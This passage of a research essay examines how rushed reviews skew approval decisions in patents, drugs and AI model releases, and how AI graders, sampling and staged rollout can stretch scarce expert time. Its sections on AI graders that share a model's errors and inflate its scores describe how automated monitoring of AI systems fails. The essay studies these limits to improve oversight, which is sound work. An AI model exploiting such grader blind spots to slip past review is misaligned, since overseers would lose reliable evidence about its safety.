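Many of the extra patents were probably mistakes. With less time, examiners searched less for prior art and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare. Their patents were less likely to win approval in both Europe and Japan, where patent offices have similar rules but spend more on each application. In *Comments on Examination Time Goals* (2017), submitted to the patent office, Frakes and Wasserman estimated that the office would issue 40,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time as those at grade GS-7. They urged the office to test this with controlled experiments.

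The examiners' time allowance is more like a limit on person-hours than a short access window, because an application can wait years for a decision while the examiner spends only a few days on it.

### Why haste favours one answer

American law presumes that an invention deserves a patent unless the examiner explains why it does not. Examiners can grant a patent with almost no justification, but even a weak rejection takes time to write. The applicant can also respond to a rejection, which gives the examiner more work later. An examiner who runs out of time therefore has good reason to grant the patent.

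In a simple model, the default outcome determines which mistakes rushed reviewers make. Suppose a hospital group reviews 100 AI programs, of which 80 are sound and 20 are unsound. It can either release each program unless reviewers prove it unsound, or hold each one back unless they prove it sound. Either proof takes 20 hours on average, and reviewers who have not yet finished are equally likely to finish in any given hour, so the chance that they fail to finish within h hours is e^(−h/20).

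| Review time per program | Wrong gos if release is the default | Wrong no-gos if holding back is the default |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2.7 | 10.8 |
| 20 hours | 7.4 | 29.4 |
| 10 hours | 12.1 | 48.5 |

A shorter review leads to more wrong gos when the default is to release, and more wrong no-gos when the default is to hold back. If a wrong go is nine times as harmful as a wrong no-go, holding back is the better default at every length in the table. At 20 hours, for example, the wrong gos under the release rule do as much harm as 66 wrong no-gos, compared with 29 under the hold-back rule. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, release would be the better default. In practice, proving that a program is sound may take much longer than finding one serious fault, which would increase the harm from holding back by default.

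Drug approval does not fit this model neatly. A company has to show that its drug is safe and effective, so haste should lead to more wrong rejections. That may be happening, because safety data cannot reveal good drugs that the FDA turned down. Carpenter and colleagues note that a rejection before the deadline often just returns the work to the company, with little risk to the agency's reputation.

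Cohen and colleagues think informal pressure still favours approval. Regulators are often judged by how many drugs they approve. Companies and patients may protest immediately when regulators reject a drug, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to emerge. Which decision is easier therefore depends on the consequences for reviewers as well as on who has the burden of proof.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release by withholding its recommendation, so a launch can go ahead before the review is finished. Claude Opus 4.6 was released even though Apollo Research had given no verdict. When a hospital committee has to approve each purchase, a shortage of time may instead lead it to reject or postpone a useful program. But when a supplier adds an AI feature to software the hospital already uses, the feature may go live unless somebody objects.

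### Reports of rushed testing at AI developers

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that some safety staff had felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had already set the launch date. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. A member of the team responsible for the tests said they were done in a single week, and that this was enough time but tight. A company spokesperson said that the launch had been stressful but that OpenAI had not cut corners. Outside red-teaming had started much earlier.

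In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days on GPT-4o and had no time to double-check their results. According to the newspaper's sources, an analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, its ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's published assessment had rated this risk "medium", which was low enough for release under the company's rules. If the newspaper's account is right, this is a rare case in which more time might have changed the decision.

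The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, though METR reported having three weeks. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Testers made similar complaints to Axios in July 2026.

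These reports are good evidence that some staff felt rushed and some testing windows became shorter, but weak evidence that deadlines caused wrong approvals. Most of the sources were anonymous, people with complaints are more likely to talk to reporters, and nobody tested the same model for longer to see whether the decision would change. OpenAI's point about automation is reasonable, because software can run more tests in a week than people once ran in a month. But automation helps less with problems that testers discover only by following up surprising results.

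Developers could provide better evidence by recording the planned launch date before testing starts, then publishing whether the results changed the date or the limits on release. If neither changed over many launches, outsiders would have reason to doubt that the tests influenced the decision. Launch dates do sometimes change. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the model it later released as gpt-oss, saying it needed more time for safety tests.

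### The case for deadlines

Delay also does harm. Before the FDA had deadlines, its critics complained more about slow approvals than about which drugs it rejected. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The Mercatus Center, a research group that generally favours lighter regulation, points out that strict approval standards can deprive patients of helpful treatments now and discourage companies from developing new ones.

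This gain can be roughly compared with the possible harm. If deadlines caused all of the difference in the corrected 2008 figures, they raised the rate of serious safety problems among near-deadline drugs from 5% to 15%. Those made up 28% of the drugs, so deadlines would have caused about 2.8 extra problems per 100 drugs. If deadlines also caused the whole 14-month fall in review times, the same 100 drugs would have reached patients a total of 1,400 months earlier. That would be one extra serious problem for every 500 months of earlier access.

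Whether this is a good trade depends on how many patients the drugs helped and how much harm the unsafe ones did. The calculation probably overstates how much deadlines sped up reviews, because the fees also paid for more reviewers. It may also overstate how many of the safety problems deadlines caused. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may have done more good than harm. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of black box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law.

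More time per case can also create a queue. A patent examiner with 1,800 working hours a year could review about 77 AI applications at the GS-14 allowance but only 40 at the GS-7 allowance. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge this tradeoff and suggest that the patent office could raise fees to pay for more examination. Hospital review teams such as Stanford's face the same tradeoff.

Without a deadline, a review may never end, because experts can always think of another test. They also have a personal reason to keep testing, because they may be blamed if they approve a harmful program, while patients who miss out on a good one will rarely know whose caution delayed it.

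An organisation can keep a deadline and still reduce the rush before it. Cohen and colleagues suggest capping monthly drug approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months. In an average year the cap would not have affected the FDA, whose December approvals were just under twice the average for other months, but it would have affected regulators elsewhere. They also suggest a "holding tank", in which drugs approved during a busy period get one more review before they go on sale. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a small group on the planned date and wait for experts to finish their review before releasing it to everyone else.

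## Can a sound judgment be reached with less expert time?

Experts can often judge a system with less work, but the savings are modest and shrink when failures are rare. An AI grader, a model that marks another model's outputs, can roughly halve the number of outputs experts must read if its marks track theirs closely. Choosing cases well also saves some reading. Other procedures, such as shuffling the cases, produce more reliable judgments from the same hours of review. The studies of AI graders mostly concern single outputs, but the statistical methods apply to whole systems. Hardly any of this evidence comes from real deployment decisions.

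### Correcting an AI grader

An AI grader can mark thousands of outputs cheaply, but the failure rate it reports may be wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to correct it with a small random sample that experts grade too. The estimate is

corrected rate = AI's rate on the large set + (experts' rate − AI's rate on the double-graded sample).

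Suppose the grader marks 4% of 10,000 outputs as failures. On another 400 outputs, experts find failures in 6% and the grader in 4.5%. The corrected rate is 4% + 1.5% = 5.5%. Its 95% interval is

corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(V/n + W/N),

where V is the variance of the difference between the expert's and the AI's grades, n is the number of double-graded outputs, W is the variance of the AI's grades and N is the size of the large set. V depends on whether the experts and the AI find the same failures. Both graders in the table fit the percentages above.

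| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that experts and grader both mark | 15 | 6 |
| Failures that only experts mark | 9 | 18 |
| Failures that only the grader marks | 3 | 12 |
| Agreement with experts | 97% | 92.5% |
| Corrected rate | 5.5% ± 1.7 points | 5.5% ± 2.7 points |

The experts' 400 grades alone would give an estimate of 6% ± 2.3 points. Grader A adds as much precision as another 320 expert grades, which would take 16 hours at three minutes each. Grader B makes the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving a poor grader less weight. With that change, grader B adds as much precision as about 25 extra expert grades.

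Grader B looks good on paper because it agrees with experts on 92.5% of outputs. But a grader that passed everything would agree with them on 94% and contribute nothing. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the saving depends on the correlation r between the two sets of grades. The AI can stretch the expert sample by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − r²).

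The limit is 2 for grader A, whose r is 0.71, and 1.07 for grader B, whose r is 0.25. Dorner and colleagues also prove that the factor cannot exceed two when the grader is wrong at least as often as the model it grades. In their experiments, factors above two were rare and occurred when leading models graded much weaker ones. This is a serious constraint for anyone testing a new frontier model. It matters less when checking is much easier than doing the task, as when a grader compares the doses in a draft note with those in the patient's record.

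The method also helps less when failures are rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) studies a similar correction and finds that its advantage over human grading is greatest when the rate is near 50%, far above the failure rate most hospitals would accept. If the experts and the AI grader both find no failures in 299 random outputs, the grader could still be missing failures in up to 1% of all outputs, and more AI grades cannot lower that limit. Ruling out a 0.1% failure rate still takes about 3,000 expert grades, unless there is separate evidence that the grader catches such failures.

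Developers must also keep the double-graded sample separate from the examples they use to improve the grader. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing the same data makes the confidence intervals too narrow. The correction only brings the AI's marks into line with the experts'. If the experts can't tell that a note omits an allergy, the corrected rate won't reflect that failure either.

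### How well AI graders agree with experts

AI graders agree with experts most when the criteria leave little room for judgment. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, uses factual checks, such as whether a calculated value falls within a set range. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts from 44 occupations chose between work by AI models and work by professionals, which involves more taste. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models with physicians who had scored answers to clinical cases. The table gives the best of these three models for each task.

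| Task | AI grader and experts agree | Experts agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Factual checks on professional work (*MKA*) | 96% | 99.8% |
| Emergency department cases (Buckley) | 91% | 88% |
| Difficult published cases (Buckley) | 87% | 92% |
| Patient management cases (Buckley) | 84% | 95% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases (Buckley) | 68% | 67% |
| Work in 44 occupations (Patwardhan) | 66% | 71% |

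An AI grader could save a lot of expert time in work like that of Patwardhan and colleagues, where each comparison took an expert over an hour. Grading one model with nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks would take about 2,000 person-hours if experts made every comparison separately. Even so, Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider their AI grader a full substitute for experts.

A model that grades one task well may grade another badly. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude and 30% for GPT-5. Buckley and colleagues got more consistent results by training a smaller model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians matched or exceeded physicians' agreement with each other on three of the five tasks. A hospital could run such a grader on its own computers, but it may also learn to be as lenient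 as the few physicians whose scores it was trained on.

AI graders can agree with experts overall and still miss the errors that matter most. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six downloadable models as graders of German hospital documents. The models caught between 13% and 90% of the harmful errors in letters to patients, depending on the model and its instructions. The researchers calculated that replacing the expert panel with AI would change the preferred text in 41.7% of comparisons.

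AI graders may also be too lenient. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed part of patients' messages and checked whether models detected that information was missing. Four AI graders approved between 66% and 84% of 50 responses, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The study is small, but the gap between the clinicians suggests that the expert standard is uncertain too. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians who compared the same two answers agreed only 74% to 77% of the time.

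### When the grader shares the model's mistakes

A grader is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that AI graders inflate the scores of models weaker than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as right if they would have given it too. The effect is strongest when the grader and the model come from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Yet of the 49 healthcare studies reviewed in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), 27 used only GPT models as graders and 13 involved no human experts.

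Choosing a grader from another company may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36), but both models accepted a false claim almost as often in mixed pairs (8.9% of the time) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With another way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

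The arithmetic explains why. If two models accept shares p and q of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of r, they both accept

p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

Suppose two model graders each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims, and if it is 0.26, both accept 8.2%. Replacing one of them with a model that accepts only 10% would lower the shared figure to 6.3%, even at the higher correlation. A more accurate grader is therefore often a better choice than a less closely related one.

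An expert sample still corrects the bias that shared mistakes cause. But the experts then have to find most of the failures themselves, so the grader saves them little time.

### Choosing which cases experts read

Experts learn little from reading outputs that are almost certainly fine. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposes sending experts mostly the cases where the AI is unsure. A simple average would then overstate the failure rate, so each case gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection.

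| | Grader unsure | Grader confident |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Outputs that experts read | 200 | 200 |
| Failures they find | 40 | 2 |
| Weight of each failure | 5 | 45 |
| Estimated failures in the group | 200 | 90 |

In this invented example, the estimated failure rate is 290 out of 10,000, or 2.9%. Without the weights, it would be 42 out of 400, or 10.5%, which could easily lead to a wrong decision not to deploy. Reviewing the 400 outputs gives about as precise an estimate as reviewing nearly 600 random ones, which would take over nine hours longer at three minutes per output.

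The method works badly if the grader is often confident and wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) notes that poor measures of uncertainty lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals. If the experts had read only 20 of the confident outputs, each failure they found would count as 450 and raise the estimated failure rate by 4.5 percentage points. Experts should therefore read a fair number of the outputs the grader is confident about.

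High-stakes cases need the same weights if they are oversampled. A hospital might make children half of the sample although they are 5% of its patients. It can estimate the failure rate for children directly from their cases, but must give those cases less weight when it estimates the overall rate. If mistakes do more harm to children, the hospital can account for that afterwards by multiplying each group's failure rate by the harm a failure does to that group.

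After seeing a few failures, experts may also want to choose the next cases by hunch. Most methods for combining human and AI grades assume that earlier results don't affect which cases are reviewed next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). Newer versions of these methods and some sequential tests allow earlier results to affect the choice, but a plain average of the grades on cases chosen by hunch isn't a useful estimate.

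### Getting more from the same hours

The simple procedure with the best experimental support is to record one's own answer before seeing the AI's. In the experiment with imaginary aliens, people who answered first repeated fewer of the AI's mistakes, particularly when they worked against a timer. No comparable experiment has tested experts reviewing a system before release. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary care physicians wrote their own plans first. The share of plans that followed clinical guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0% after the physicians saw the AI's recommendations, but no group saw them first, so it isn't possible to tell whether the order helped.

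Writing a full answer takes longer than checking one, so for a long document such as a discharge summary, a reviewer could instead list the five or six facts it must contain, then look for them. This would also make omissions easier to spot.

Shuffling the cases takes almost no effort. The insect experiment showed that order can change trained people's estimate of a system's accuracy, but nobody seems to have tested whether shuffling leads to better deployment decisions. A random order can still begin with a run of errors, so each reviewer should get a different order to let their biases partly cancel out. AI graders need similar treatment, because they reversed between 17% and 34% of their verdicts when Pakull and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries.

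Hiding the supplier's name guards against its reputation influencing the experts, but a model's style can still reveal the supplier. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the labels from the work their experts compared, but Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Planting known errors reveals how many failures a reviewer misses. Suppose a hospital adds 20 faulty outputs to the set and the reviewer catches 14, or 70%. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be as low as 46%. The hospital would then need about 650 clean cases, instead of 427, to rule out a 1% failure rate. The 20 extra cases take an hour to read, and the hospital must exclude them when it calculates the failure rate. If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high.

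There is little evidence on whether planted errors improve the final decision. A related check is to give every reviewer some of the same cases. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts each graded 200 answers, including 15 control items, and the researchers dropped one expert whose grades stood out. This check identifies reviewers who grade unusually, but such a reviewer may occasionally be the only one who noticed a problem.

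Fixing the acceptance criteria in advance stops reviewers from lowering their standard to suit the system. But it conflicts with the finding that people discover some of their criteria only by grading. A reasonable compromise is to grade 20 outputs, settle the criteria and the highest acceptable failure rate, and then judge the system on new outputs. The trial round takes each reviewer an hour.

Clear criteria probably make experts more consistent, though no experiment here isolates the effect. The experts who applied *MKA*'s factual checks agreed almost perfectly, but in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), only 46.7% of pairs of human scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other. The tasks also differed, which may explain some of the gap. A list of factual checks can also leave out something important, even if experts agree on every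 item.

Reviewers should also record their verdicts before they discuss them, because the formula for shared errors applies to people too. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of failures. If their misses are independent, 9% of failures get past both of them. If talking first gives their misses a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 19.5%, and the second reviewer catches far fewer of the failures the first one missed. Discussion is still useful for settling disagreements once the verdicts are recorded. This advice rests on probability theory, since no known experiment has compared discussing before and after recording verdicts in a review of an AI system.

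### Releasing to a few users first

Limited release moves part of the review to after the decision to deploy. A hospital might turn on a program in one department, have experts check some of its outputs, and decide beforehand what would make it turn the program off. Patients benefit sooner if the program is good. The experts also see how staff respond to its output, which a silent trial can't show. The total expert time may not fall, but less of it delays the launch.

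The hospital can estimate how much harm a bad program would do before it stops. Let k be the number of failures experts must find before they turn the program off, c the share of outputs they check, and s the share of failures they catch. On average, the number of failures before it stops is

k / (c × s).

If experts check a quarter of outputs, catch 70% of the failures in those outputs and stop the program at the second failure they find, the program will fail an average of 2 / (0.25 × 0.7), or about 11, times before they stop it. The program's failure rate affects only how long this takes. With 20 patients a day, they would stop a program that fails 5% of the time after about 11 days, and one that fails 1% of the time after about 57. This rule would eventually stop any imperfect program, so a real trial needs an end date or a sequential test based on the failure rate.

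Experts could instead read every output before anyone acts on it. On average, they would let through slightly less than one failure before stopping the program. At three minutes per output, reading them all takes an hour a day rather than 15 minutes.

Limited release is acceptable when the department can tolerate that many failures, notice them quickly and correct them. A program that drafts appointment letters probably qualifies. A program that might miss early cancers is a poor candidate unless radiologists also read every scan, because its mistakes may go unnoticed for years.

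Monitoring also has to measure the right thing. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a primary care AI system that an early study linked to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. A later randomised trial of essentially the same system found better treatment plans but no statistically significant reduction in treatment failure within 14 days. An AI grader could take over some of the monitoring, but none of the studies in Li and colleagues' healthcare review tested whether a grader's standards stay the same over time.

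Even a small release may be too much when the possible harm is irreversible. A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, or make someone forget how to culture a pathogen. Stopping after the first failure doesn't help if that failure is a catastrophe, and a trial without incidents is weak evidence that rare harms won't occur later. Experts have to look for such harms before anyone outside the test can use the system and, for the most capable models, before the developer's own staff use it in their work.
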